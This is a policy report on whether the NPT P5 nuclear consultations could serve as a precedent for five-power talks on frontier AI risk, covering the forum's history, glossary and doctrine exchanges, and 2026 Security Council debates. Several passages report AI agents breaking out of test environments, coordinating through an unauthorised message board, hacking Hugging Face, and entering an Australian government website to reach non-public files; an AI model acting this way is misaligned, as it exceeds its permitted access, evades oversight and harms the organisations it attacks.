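# The NPT P5 Process as a Precedent for Five-Power Talks on Frontier AI

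## What the P5 process is and how it works

The P5 process is a series of closed consultations on nuclear matters among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five states that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. They held their first conference in London in September 2009 and their tenth in Paris in December 2021. Officials have continued to meet since then at lower levels. Some officials prefer the name "N5", because "P5" properly means the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are the same five countries.

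The P5 process has no authority over any state's arsenal. It has produced a glossary of nuclear terms, exchanges on nuclear doctrine (when and why each state would use its weapons), common headings for national reports, and joint statements, including one by the five leaders in January 2022 on preventing nuclear war. Whether the same five governments should open a similar channel on the worst risks from advanced AI depends partly on what the process has achieved and partly on its basis in a treaty.

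### The NPT bargain

The NPT, in force since 1970, is a bargain between unequal parties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and five states meet that definition. Every other state that joins gives up nuclear weapons and accepts checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that civilian nuclear material is not used in bombs. In return, these non-nuclear-weapon states get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise about disarmament. Diplomats call non-proliferation, peaceful uses and disarmament the treaty's three pillars. Of the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

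Under Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and bring about nuclear disarmament, and also on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The article binds all parties, as the five point out, but they are the only parties with nuclear weapons. It sets no deadline, and the five hold that disarmament has to come step by step, as international security allows. Many non-nuclear-weapon states regard the duty as unconditional and disarmament as long overdue. In 2017 a large group of them negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the five jointly oppose.

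Parties debate these issues at the Review Conference, normally held every five years, with preparatory meetings in between. Success usually means adopting a final document by consensus, so a single state can block it. The 2005 conference produced no such document, but the 2010 conference agreed on a 64-point action plan. The parties failed again in 2015 because they disagreed over the timetable for talks on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the pandemic then delayed the 2020 conference until 2022. The P5 usually time their own meetings to prepare for the next NPT meeting, and much of what they produce is documents to submit there.

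### Two roles, one list of states

The five are also the permanent, veto-holding members of the Security Council, but the two statuses are not legally connected. The UN Charter of 1945 names the permanent members, while the NPT defines nuclear-weapon states by the date of their first nuclear test. *The "P5 Process" History and What to Expect in 2015* (Chandley, 2015), a briefing for the British American Security Information Council, calls the forum's usual name inaccurate for this reason. The two lists did not match when the NPT entered into force, because the government in Taipei still held China's seat on the Council. The People's Republic, which had tested a bomb in 1964, took over the seat only in October 1971. France and the People's Republic did not join the NPT until 1992.

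In practice the five combine their roles as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT and permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Chinese ambassador Li Song did so in February 2019, when he briefed the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral negotiating body in Geneva, on the latest P5 meeting. France, as chair in 2021, told the same body that the P5 had "a special responsibility in maintaining international peace and security", which is the Council's language rather than the NPT's.

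The five powers' Security Council role could extend to AI, since the Charter covers peace and security in general, but their NPT role could not. Nothing in the treaty singles out these five on AI or obliges them to negotiate about it, and the treaty obligation seems to be a large part of why the nuclear forum has lasted. Berger and Chalmers (2014) argued in *The Art of the Possible* that the five shared an interest in being seen to take their NPT duties seriously, partly to set themselves apart from the nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. They thought this was why none of the five had walked out despite that year's crisis over Ukraine. Governments in a five-power AI channel would need some other reason to keep taking part when relations are bad.

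### How it began

After the 2005 Review Conference failed, the British government worried that the 2010 conference would fail too. In June 2007 the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, spoke of the need to engage the other nuclear-weapon states on transparency and confidence-building. The defence secretary, Des Browne, made a concrete proposal at the Conference on Disarmament on 5 February 2008, offering to host "a technical conference of P5 nuclear laboratories" on how to verify nuclear disarmament. The reasoning was that states dismantling warheads under an agreement would each want proof that the others had done the same, and weapons scientists would have to work out what proof was possible. Working on that problem together would build confidence among the five, which would make further cuts easier. Browne added that none of this should undermine the credibility of Britain's existing deterrent.

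By the time the five states met in London on 3–4 September 2009, the agenda had widened and the participants were mostly policy officials, according to Hoell and Persbo (2020). Their study, *Overcoming disunity*, was written for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, and drew on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts. The five discussed their doctrines and capabilities, shared definitions of nuclear terms, and how to respond to nuclear accidents. Drawing on a leaked US embassy cable, Chandley describes an uncomfortable meeting at which some delegations were much more open than others. France, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on joint accident response, but China and Russia did not feel able to. Chandley knew of no later work on the subject.

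The five also made little progress on verification, Browne's original topic. Hoell (2019) found in *The P5 Process* that experts from the five met on verification in London in April 2012, but otherwise states mostly briefed each other on their bilateral projects. Russia did not treat the subject as a priority and worried about giving away sensitive weapons information to non-nuclear-weapon states. The five left verification out of their 2019 work plan. A proposal for scientists to solve a shared technical problem had thus become a forum for diplomats before its first session, and the technical problem never became its main business. An AI channel conceived as a meeting of technical experts could change in the same way.

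The P5 process dates from September 2009, and its regular meetings from 2011, though sources disagree about when it began. Berger and Chalmers write that the five first convened in 2007, although they too place the first high-level conference in London in 2009. Any contacts in 2007 came before Browne had made his proposal. Other accounts count from 2010, presumably because the regular meetings followed that year's action plan, but there was no P5 conference in 2010, and France announced its 2011 meeting as the start of regular consultations. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the five's statements and the chairs' briefings from all ten conferences, and this official record confirms the 2009 date. In their 2016 statement the five date the first such conference to 2009, and in their December 2021 communiqué they describe the process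 as established twelve years earlier.

### The machinery

The P5 process has no charter, no secretariat and no written rules of procedure. One state at a time acts as coordinator, or chair, normally for about a year. The coordinator calls the meetings, hosts the formal conference if there is one, and usually speaks for the group to outsiders. P5 officials defended this looseness to Hoell and Persbo, saying that the forum was "inherently informal", that its rhythm had formed by practice, and that it had to stay flexible to adjust to events. Some of the five may also fear that a more formal body would gradually draw them into negotiations they do not want.

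The rotation is a custom that a chair can let lapse, and much depends on how much the state in the chair wants to do. After the London conference of 2015, the five welcomed a French offer to host the next one, but the United States hosted it instead, in 2016. France was then expected to host in 2017 and Russia in 2018, but neither did. China took over as coordinator in July 2018 and by December had convened two rounds of ambassadors' talks, a meeting of heads of delegation and a session on doctrine. A formal conference followed in January 2019.

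The five publish nothing jointly unless all of them accept it. Joint statements therefore tend to record positions the five already share, and disagreements stay private. When Hoell and Persbo suggested that the five publish a neutral account of where they differ, officials dismissed the idea as unrealistic because they feared embarrassing one another and making the talks harder.

Work goes on at several levels:

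- Formal conferences bring together senior officials, though not foreign ministers. In Beijing in 2019 China sent an assistant foreign minister, Russia a deputy minister, the United States an under secretary of state, and France and the United Kingdom directors from their foreign ministries.
- Principals' meetings are shorter sessions in which senior officials take stock, usually on the margins of an NPT preparatory meeting or of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.
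- Ambassadors meet in Geneva when the coordinator calls them together. In Vienna, where the IAEA sits, the British ambassador started monthly dinners on peaceful uses.
- Experts meet in working groups. A doctrine session, as planned in 2019, would involve two or three officials from each state, possibly including military officers.

The P5 process has not routinely involved heads of state or government. In 2020 all five states voiced support for a leaders' summit, but by July they had not agreed on a date.

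Each working group has a lead country or a usual meeting place. Under the 2019 work plan, the forum's first formal one, China led on the glossary, the United Kingdom on doctrine, and France on a proposed treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. That treaty has been stalled in the Conference on Disarmament for decades. A group in Vienna covered peaceful uses of nuclear energy. China also handled contacts with Southeast Asian states about their nuclear-weapon-free zone, whose protocol the five have yet to sign. Officials were quick to say that the 2019 plan did not commit them to adopting another.

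The sessions are closed, and non-nuclear-weapon states mostly get only a statement or briefing afterwards. Access has widened a little over the years. The five met civil society representatives during the Geneva conference of 2013, and in 2015 they invited some non-nuclear-weapon states to a briefing and discussion for the first time. Since then they have regularly briefed the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states that includes Germany and Japan. Around the London conference of 2020, King's College London and the European Leadership Network ran unofficial workshops for experts, some with officials present, and took the results to a plenary session with the five. In 2021 the five decided to pilot a network of young academics, which still runs alongside the official talks. None of these outsiders has a say in what the five discuss. Browne himself came to regret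 how the forum had turned out, and told the Arms Control Association in 2014 that Britain had inadvertently "created a cartel".

The table lists the formal conferences to the end of 2021, with the Principals' meetings that partly filled the gaps.

| Date and place | Host or chair | Level | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 September 2009, London | United Kingdom | Formal conference | First joint statement; discussion of shared nuclear definitions |
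| 30 June–1 July 2011, Paris | France | Formal conference | Working group on a glossary |
| 27–29 June 2012, Washington | United States | Formal conference | Work plan for the glossary group under China; tour of the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center |
| 18–19 April 2013, Geneva | Russia | Formal conference | French lead on a common form for national reports |
| 14–15 April 2014, Beijing | China | Formal conference | Common reporting framework, with national reports |
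| 4–5 February 2015, London | United Kingdom | Formal conference | First session with invited non-nuclear-weapon states; plan to release the first glossary |
| 14–15 September 2016, Washington | United States | Formal conference | Joint statement on the nuclear test-ban treaty |
| 28 April 2018, Geneva | No formal host in 2017 or 2018 | Principals | Stocktaking only |
| 30 January 2019, Beijing | China | Formal conference | Five-point work plan |
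| 12–13 February 2020, London | United Kingdom | Formal conference | Agreement to continue doctrine talks past the next Review Conference |
| 8 July 2021, online | France | Principals | Review of the 2019 work plan |
| 2–3 December 2021, Paris | France | Formal conference | Second edition of the glossary; pilot network of young academics |

The 2014 reporting framework shows how the five get something done. The 2010 action plan had asked them to report on their disarmament steps by the 2014 preparatory meeting and encouraged them to agree on a standard form. France took the lead, the five agreed on a form, and each submitted a report on time. The form was a list of headings and did not require any numbers. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were already willing to publish some weapons totals, but China and Russia were not. China's disarmament section dealt almost entirely with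 doctrine and policy. Berger and Chalmers found little new data across the five reports. They also noted that many non-nuclear-weapon states believed the exercise had happened only because the action plan set a deadline.

That belief is hard to test, but it fits the sequence of events. An outside body set a deadline, one of the five drafted the text, and the group settled on a version that its least open members could accept. An AI channel among the same five could copy the last two steps fairly easily, but without a Review Conference it would have no outside deadline unless its members agreed to answer to some other body.

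### What an AI channel would be about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, analysing documents or answering questions in biology, whereas older programs did one job each. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next, so the subject of a forum on frontier AI would keep changing, unlike that of a forum on warheads. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from frontier models. Such harm could come from misuse, for example if someone used a model to make a biological weapon or to launch cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. It could also come from loss of human control, if AI systems acted in ways that the people responsible for them did not intend and could not stop.

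This report examines a hypothetical closed forum on those risks among the five, built along the lines just described. There is no public record of any government formally proposing one.

Governments have discussed a narrower subject among fewer states. In the autumn of 2026 Chinese, Russian and US officials were talking about a possible joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, a Bulgarian report relaying the South China Morning Post, said the item was on the draft agenda for a meeting of the three presidents and described Moscow as wary of formal limits. Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face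 à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026); the White House had said beforehand that it expected no major breakthrough. The three countries are now due to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). France and the United Kingdom are not part of that group, and a promise to keep AI out of launch decisions would not cover the models that companies are building for other users.

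## The case for a wider forum

The main objection to a five-power AI channel is that it would shut out most of the people whom frontier AI could harm. If someone used a model to make a contagious biological weapon, every country would be in danger, but only five governments would have taken part in the talks. Non-nuclear-weapon states have made a similar complaint about the P5 process, and their experience gives some idea of how outsiders might treat an AI version.

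### What outsiders wanted from the nuclear five

Many non-nuclear-weapon states welcomed the P5 process at first. The five had no other regular forum of their own on nuclear matters, and outsiders hoped the talks would lead to joint cuts, or at least more openness. The 2010 action plan set subjects for the five to work on, including arsenal reductions, a smaller role for nuclear weapons in their doctrines, and transparency.

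Reporting became the test of whether the five were serious about disarmament. In 2000, NPT parties agreed that every state should report regularly on how it was carrying out Article VI. Without figures, non-nuclear-weapon states could not tell whether the five were meeting this obligation. In 2012 the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states that the five now brief regularly, proposed a standard form with entries for the numbers of warheads and delivery vehicles. The five instead wrote their own form, which had headings but did not require numbers.

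The P5 process also made it easier for the five to coordinate their refusals. In March 2013 Norway hosted a conference in Oslo on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. More than 120 states came, but the five consulted each other and all stayed away. Many of those states had hoped that the five would prepare for disarmament together, but saw them cooperating to defend their arsenals. They already thought of the five as a cartel when Browne said a year later that Britain had helped to create one.

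Two more conferences followed Oslo, in Mexico and Austria, and then negotiations at the UN, which the five boycotted. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing, using or threatening to use them. Its preamble lists "the slow pace of nuclear disarmament" as a concern. It does not mention the P5 process, and frustration with the pace was older than the forum, so the treaty is only weak evidence that closed meetings drive outsiders away. Most of these states would probably have accepted closed meetings that produced cuts, but they had lost faith that the five would deliver them if everyone else waited.

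The ban treaty has been in force since January 2021, but none of the five has signed it, and no state has given up a warhead because of it. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which calls on states to keep human control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, but it is only a recommendation to the states that have the weapons. A wide forum on frontier AI could similarly produce a text that most of the world supports but the governments with the leading AI companies ignore.

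Outsiders would also start from a weaker legal position on AI, because they would have no equivalent of Article VI under which to demand reports. The case for including them therefore has to rest on the harm they might suffer.

### What the AI experts asked for

In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an AI agent developed by the US company OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June. (An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools.) The Indian Express reported that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Australia would have no seat in a five-power channel, so its government would have to rely on one of the five to share what that country knew. As a close US ally, Australia might well get that information, but a state on bad terms with Washington could not count on it.

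Albanese made his announcement on 23 September, the day the Security Council met to discuss frontier AI. The Council had taken up AI before, under British, US and South Korean presidencies in 2023, 2024 and 2025. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes the September meeting as the Council's first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France held the presidency and invited the heads of three AI companies and a leading researcher to brief members.

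Dario Amodei, who runs the US company Anthropic, asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems for states to evaluate frontier models and verify their capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds requests for common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents.

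Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He too wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. He also asked for a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities.

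Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

These proposals need different numbers of states. A few governments could start work on testing standards if they included those whose companies build the most capable models. A ban on using AI for biological weapons would need nearly every state, because someone could misuse a model almost anywhere. It is harder to say how many states incident reporting, which all three men wanted, would need. The company and its home government will often know first that something has gone wrong, but the victim may be in any country.

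The best-known incident of the year fits a small forum fairly well. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Its co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Council that the company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable US tools had more restrictions. American and Chinese officials could have learned a good deal from this incident by talking to each other, but they would have had much less reason to think of the Australian website.

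### What the five told the Council

France and the United Kingdom wanted international rules. France argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI, according to KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*, an Associated Press report.

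The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous testing of frontier models, for governments to be able to see what the companies are doing, and for stronger defences in case testing fails. In the speech, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he also committed Britain to making AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and to working towards a single set of global principles and standards. The G20 includes all five powers, along with countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, but most states are not members.

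The United States opposed any global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said his government supported international dialogue on new technologies, but that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He thought the Council and similar bodies should share best practices and help states build their own expertise. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that each country's representatives should then make rules for their own people.

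China took almost the opposite view. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency response measures, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), a Russian account that draws on Politico. Fu also attacked the idea of a "petty us-versus-them clique" in technology, which dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* took as a reference to the United States.

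Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Western states dominate the Council, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have so few seats that they would hardly be heard. According to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, he wanted AI-enabled computer attacks to go to a new UN mechanism on information security, and military uses of AI to stay with a group of government experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. He also complained about Western summits on military AI that leave out most developing countries. Russia would accept a multilateral dialogue on AI if it was inclusive, worked by consensus and took place between states.

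Russia had made the same objection in December 2024, when Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired a Council meeting on AI. The Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, told members that "we do not regard the Security Council as the appropriate platform" (UN Security Council verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2024). He said that AI was a global issue and that it would be wrong to confine the discussion to the Council. At the same meeting, Fu said that "a handful of countries" should not decide how the world governs AI, and that the UN should be the main channel.

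If Russia and China meant this literally, they would have to reject a five-power AI channel, which would be a third the size of the Council and have three Western members. But both belong to the P5 process, and both were talking to the United States in the autumn of 2026 about AI in nuclear command, with no developing country present. They seem to object much less to small meetings than to rules that Western governments write and others have to follow. They might therefore join a channel that wrote no rules, though they would still have to explain it to the developing countries whose cause they have taken up at the UN.

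### What other states want from a wider forum

In December 2024, some of the Council's elected members called for wider participation in AI governance. Switzerland acknowledged that the countries leading in AI sat on the Council and had a special responsibility, but said that governance would work only if it meaningfully included all states and other stakeholders. The Algerian representative, Amar Bendjama, asked for international mechanisms on AI security in which developing countries would be "not just observers but equal architects". Guyana also wanted equal representation, and looked forward to a global fund that would help developing countries use AI.

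Guyana's request illustrates a difficulty with wide forums. Many governments worry less about a catastrophe than about being left behind, and they come to AI meetings to ask for computing power, training and money. At the Council's debate in September 2025, the president of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", as WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reported. These concerns are reasonable, but they take up much of the time in any forum that every state attends. Five governments could more easily agree to talk only about catastrophic risk.

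The UN already has a forum on AI for all states. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Council that December that this would give "every country a seat at the table". The General Assembly created both in August 2025. At the launch in New York the following month, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the resolution a significant step forward in global AI governance (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

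The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Its main task is a yearly report that draws together existing research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and is meant to inform policy without recommending it. The panel can also write shorter briefs on single topics. It published one as the General Assembly opened in September 2026, describing how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face.

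The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, and governments do not negotiate binding commitments there.

Both bodies have narrow powers. The panel cannot inspect a laboratory or make a company hand over test results, so it depends on what others publish or choose to share. The Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI. If a state's armed forces used a frontier model to attack another country's power grid, one of the cases people worry about most, the matter would fall outside their mandate. Officials from the five powers could discuss it in private, and P5 delegations have sometimes included military officers. This seems a better argument for a small channel than the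 usual claim that wide forums are too slow.

### Are wide forums too slow?

Diplomacy at the UN is slow. After the Council's debate in September 2025, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that AI was changing faster than diplomats could reach consensus. Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023, but the Assembly did not create the panel and the Dialogue until August 2025. The Geneva group on autonomous weapons, which Russia prefers to the Council, first met in 2017. Nebenzia admitted in December 2024 that it had not yet agreed even on terminology. In September 2026 it adopted a consensus report with a working definition of an autonomous weapon. Repkin cited the report as proof that the group was effective, but taking nine years to agree on a definition does little to recommend the format.

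But the five were also slow, setting up a working group on nuclear terms in 2011 and taking until 2015 to produce the first edition of their glossary. Any group that includes both the United States and Russia will take a long time to agree on wording, whether it has five members or more than a hundred. The scientific panel could describe the Hugging Face attack within about two months because scientists wrote the brief and governments did not have to approve each sentence. A wide forum can therefore publish quickly if it leaves the facts to experts and negotiates only the few questions that need it.

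Two governments can move faster than five. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, US and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. By early October, the Center on International Cooperation was writing of a narrow deal between the two countries. If speed matters most, this favors talks between those two governments alone and does little to support adding France, Russia and the United Kingdom.

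The American position is the harder obstacle to a wider forum. Without US cooperation, no international body, whatever its size, could check what OpenAI or Anthropic is doing. Still, Kratsios objected to international control of AI but accepted dialogue. By that reasoning, the United States could accept a large forum that only exchanged information but would reject a small one that set limits on its companies.

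Washington does have one reason to prefer a smaller group like the P5 process, where it can block any joint text, while a majority in the General Assembly can adopt a resolution over its objections. US views may change again. In 2024 Blinken told the Council that its members should help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", and less than two years later Kratsios rejected any new global governance structure. A later administration might return to something like Blinken's view, and it could then use the panel and the Dialogue if other governments had kept them going.

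### A closed channel that reports outward

Some of this disagreement might go away if the five met in private but regularly told other states what they had discussed. The P5 process came closest to that under the British chair of 2019–20, when experts from the unofficial workshops around the London conference could present their ideas to officials from all five governments at once.

It is hard to say how much this outreach helped. Other states could have said at the Review Conference due that spring whether they found the five more open, but the conference did not meet until 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. The outreach was also limited because an academic at a workshop cannot press a question on behalf of a government.

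A five-power AI channel could go further with little extra effort. Governments could submit written questions at each Global Dialogue, and the five could answer them at the next one. This would give the channel an outside deadline it would otherwise lack. The five might report the number and kind of serious incidents they had discussed, what tests each government runs on frontier models, and whom to contact in an emergency. They would need to agree on these items, including any numbers, before the first report was due, or the reports could turn out as thin as the nuclear ones of 2014.

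Warnings would need to be separate from any yearly report, because a government needs to know within hours if an AI agent has entered its systems. The five could promise to notify any affected state directly, including those outside the group. For a country in Australia's position, this would probably be worth more than a seat at the meetings.

Washington might accept such an arrangement, since answering questions would not oblige it to change policy. Kratsios, however, could see a standing duty to report to a UN forum as the drift he warned about. Russia and China could say the wider UN discussion remained the main one. Algeria's demand would remain unmet, because a state that receives briefings is still an observer. That may be tolerable while the five only exchange information and pass on warnings. If they began to draft rules, for example on which models companies may release, other states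 would have good reason to insist on taking part.

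## Did the glossary and the doctrine exchanges improve understanding?

If a five-power AI channel wrote no rules, its value would depend on what its members learned from each other. In the P5 process, the five have pursued this mainly through a shared glossary and exchanges on nuclear doctrine. An AI channel could copy both fairly easily. It is much harder to tell whether they worked. The glossary is public, but the five have published almost nothing about what they tell each other on doctrine.

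### How the glossary came about

According to the US National Academies, an earlier project by American and Chinese scientists led to the P5 glossary. In November 2008, after two years of work, the scientists released a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. According to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009), "assassin's mace" was one of the hardest. The Chinese expression refers to a hidden weapon or trick with which a weaker side can surprise a stronger one. The plan was to define about 100 of the terms and match the rest with an equivalent in the other language. The National Academies, which sponsored the American side, also wanted the scientists to examine the assumptions each country attached to its terms, since translation alone would not reveal them.

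The five set up a working group on the glossary at their 2011 Paris conference, saying that agreed definitions would make their consultations more efficient. China led the group, a role that suited it because the work did not require it to reveal anything about its arsenal. Experts met in Beijing every September from 2012 to 2014, and a Chinese state publisher printed the glossary in April 2015. The Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations submitted it to that year's Review Conference on behalf of all five, in its *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015* (2015).

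The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) has six chapters and defines 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The foreword says the experts worked step by step and by consensus, but does not otherwise explain how they picked the terms. It also warns that the glossary has no legal status and does not commit anyone to a position in later negotiations.

Some words were hard to translate between the four languages. English and French have separate words for safety, which is about accidents, and security, which is about theft and attack. The Chinese experts used *anquan* for safety and *anbao* for security. Russian has one ordinary word, *bezopasnost*, for both, so the Russian experts added "physical" in a chapter heading to show that they meant security. In an entry on maintaining warheads without test explosions, they used *sokhrannost*, which is closer to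 "safekeeping". The French experts headed the same entry "American programme", although the definition would fit any country and France runs its own such programme.

These small details matter when drafting a commitment in several languages. Anyone writing an AI glossary would immediately face the same problem, because Chinese and Russian speakers normally use one word for both safety and security.

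### Terms the five defined and terms they avoided

Most of the 2015 edition is technical. The chapter on non-proliferation takes up about a hundred pages, many of them on how the IAEA tracks nuclear material. The glossary also lists the symptoms of radiation sickness. Arms control and disarmament fill only ten pages, and the section on strategic policy has a single entry, nuclear parity. The five define it as a condition in which one nation's nuclear forces are "perceived to be approximately equal to those of another nation" in quantity, quality and effectiveness. They do not say whose perception counts, which is what two governments would argue about.

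The five wrote their own position into a few of the definitions. They defined transparency, for instance, as a state's "voluntary disclosure of information relating to its national security policies". Non-nuclear-weapon states that want regular reports would object to the word "voluntary". They defined nuclear disarmament as either the end state, after all the weapons have gone, or the process leading there, including "any measure contributing" to it, which is broad enough that compiling the glossary might count.

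The glossary omits the terms that cause the most trouble between governments. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) describes a May 2016 discussion at which Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, listed several of them. He began with deterrence and compellence. A state deters when it uses nuclear weapons to preserve the status quo and compels when it uses them to change it. Li doubted that anyone could separate the two in practice, because large conflicts grow out of smaller ones. If one side launches a conventional attack and the other threatens to use nuclear weapons to stop it, each can claim to be defending the status quo.

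Li's other examples were "arms race" and "threat". He said China sees an arms race as a contest for global dominance, like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Linton Brooks, a former senior American nuclear official, replied that the United States was no longer trying to outdo a particular opponent. On threats, Li said American officials look for both the capability and the intent to do harm, whereas their Chinese counterparts treat any potentially dangerous situation as a security challenge. His example was an American warhead designed to penetrate the ground before exploding. Washington considered it harmless to China because it was meant to counter North Korea, but Beijing thought it would make nuclear use more likely, whatever its purpose.

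The glossary's section on strategic policy does not include "strategic stability" either, although governments use the phrase all the time. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013) distinguishes three meanings. The narrowest is that neither side has an incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up its forces. A broader meaning is that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and the broadest is that the world or a region is at peace. The United States mostly used the narrow meaning, but its 2010 nuclear policy review used "stability" and related words 49 times without defining them. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) quotes Alexey Arbatov, a Russian arms control expert, as saying that few concepts were used, or abused, as often as strategic stability and nuclear deterrence.

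The five have not said publicly why they avoided these terms, but the consensus rule probably explains most of it. To define strategic stability, they would have had to decide whether American missile defences undermine it, as Russia and China maintain. They may also have found the vagueness useful. In 2015 and 2016 they jointly declared that further disarmament would have to take into account "all factors that could affect global strategic stability", which each government could agree to while having different factors in mind.

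### The second edition

The officials and experts Hoell interviewed for his 2019 study were generally disappointed with the first edition of the glossary. He urged the five states to define some harder terms in the second edition or, if they could not do so in time, to promise a later one that would.

Neither the glossary nor the doctrine exchanges improved understanding. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) adds 60 terms to the first edition, but these do not include deterrence or strategic stability. Work on the new edition began after the Beijing conference of January 2019. The experts met three times in Beijing that year and once in London in February 2020, and they finished in 2021. The P5 submitted the glossary as a joint working paper on 31 December 2021, four days before the Review Conference was supposed to open. In 2015 the working group had said it intended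 to revise the glossary eventually, but by 2022 it promised only to keep discussing the topics in it.

The section on strategic policy grew by three entries. One covers positive security assurances, which are promises to help a non-nuclear-weapon state that suffers or faces a nuclear attack. Another defines nuclear declaratory policy as what a state says about its nuclear forces in public statements and documents. That definition does not address how much other governments should believe those statements, which is the usual argument about China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

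The third entry, on de-targeting, is more informative. It defines de-targeting as keeping missiles "not targeted on the national territory of any state in peacetime". This wording implies that the measure lapses in wartime and may not protect ships at sea. The five leaders left out both qualifications when they repeated their de-targeting pledge in January 2022.

The new edition also has a chapter of twelve entries on verification, including one on the information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that lets inspectors take the measurements they need without seeing secrets. In several of these entries, the English text distinguishes an international "agreement" from an "arrangement" without explaining the difference. The French experts added that an arrangement is not legally binding, which is a useful clarification because governments can easily disagree about whether a promise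 binds them.

### What happens at a doctrine exchange

The five discussed doctrine from the start, sharing information on it in London in 2009 and continuing in Paris in 2011. Their joint statements of 2012 and 2013 do not mention it, but it was on the agenda again in Beijing in 2014 and at the 2015 and 2016 conferences. They held a separate session on it in 2018. At the next Beijing conference they agreed to assess each other's strategic intentions objectively, and in London in 2020 they agreed to continue the doctrine talks.

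Officials have described the doctrine exchanges only in outline. Small delegations explain their governments' policies "from their individual country perspectives", in the words of the 2014 joint statement, and tell the others what has changed. In Paris in December 2021, the five called this work "a tangible risk reduction measure". Nothing suggests that the delegations negotiate a text or exchange figures on their arsenals.

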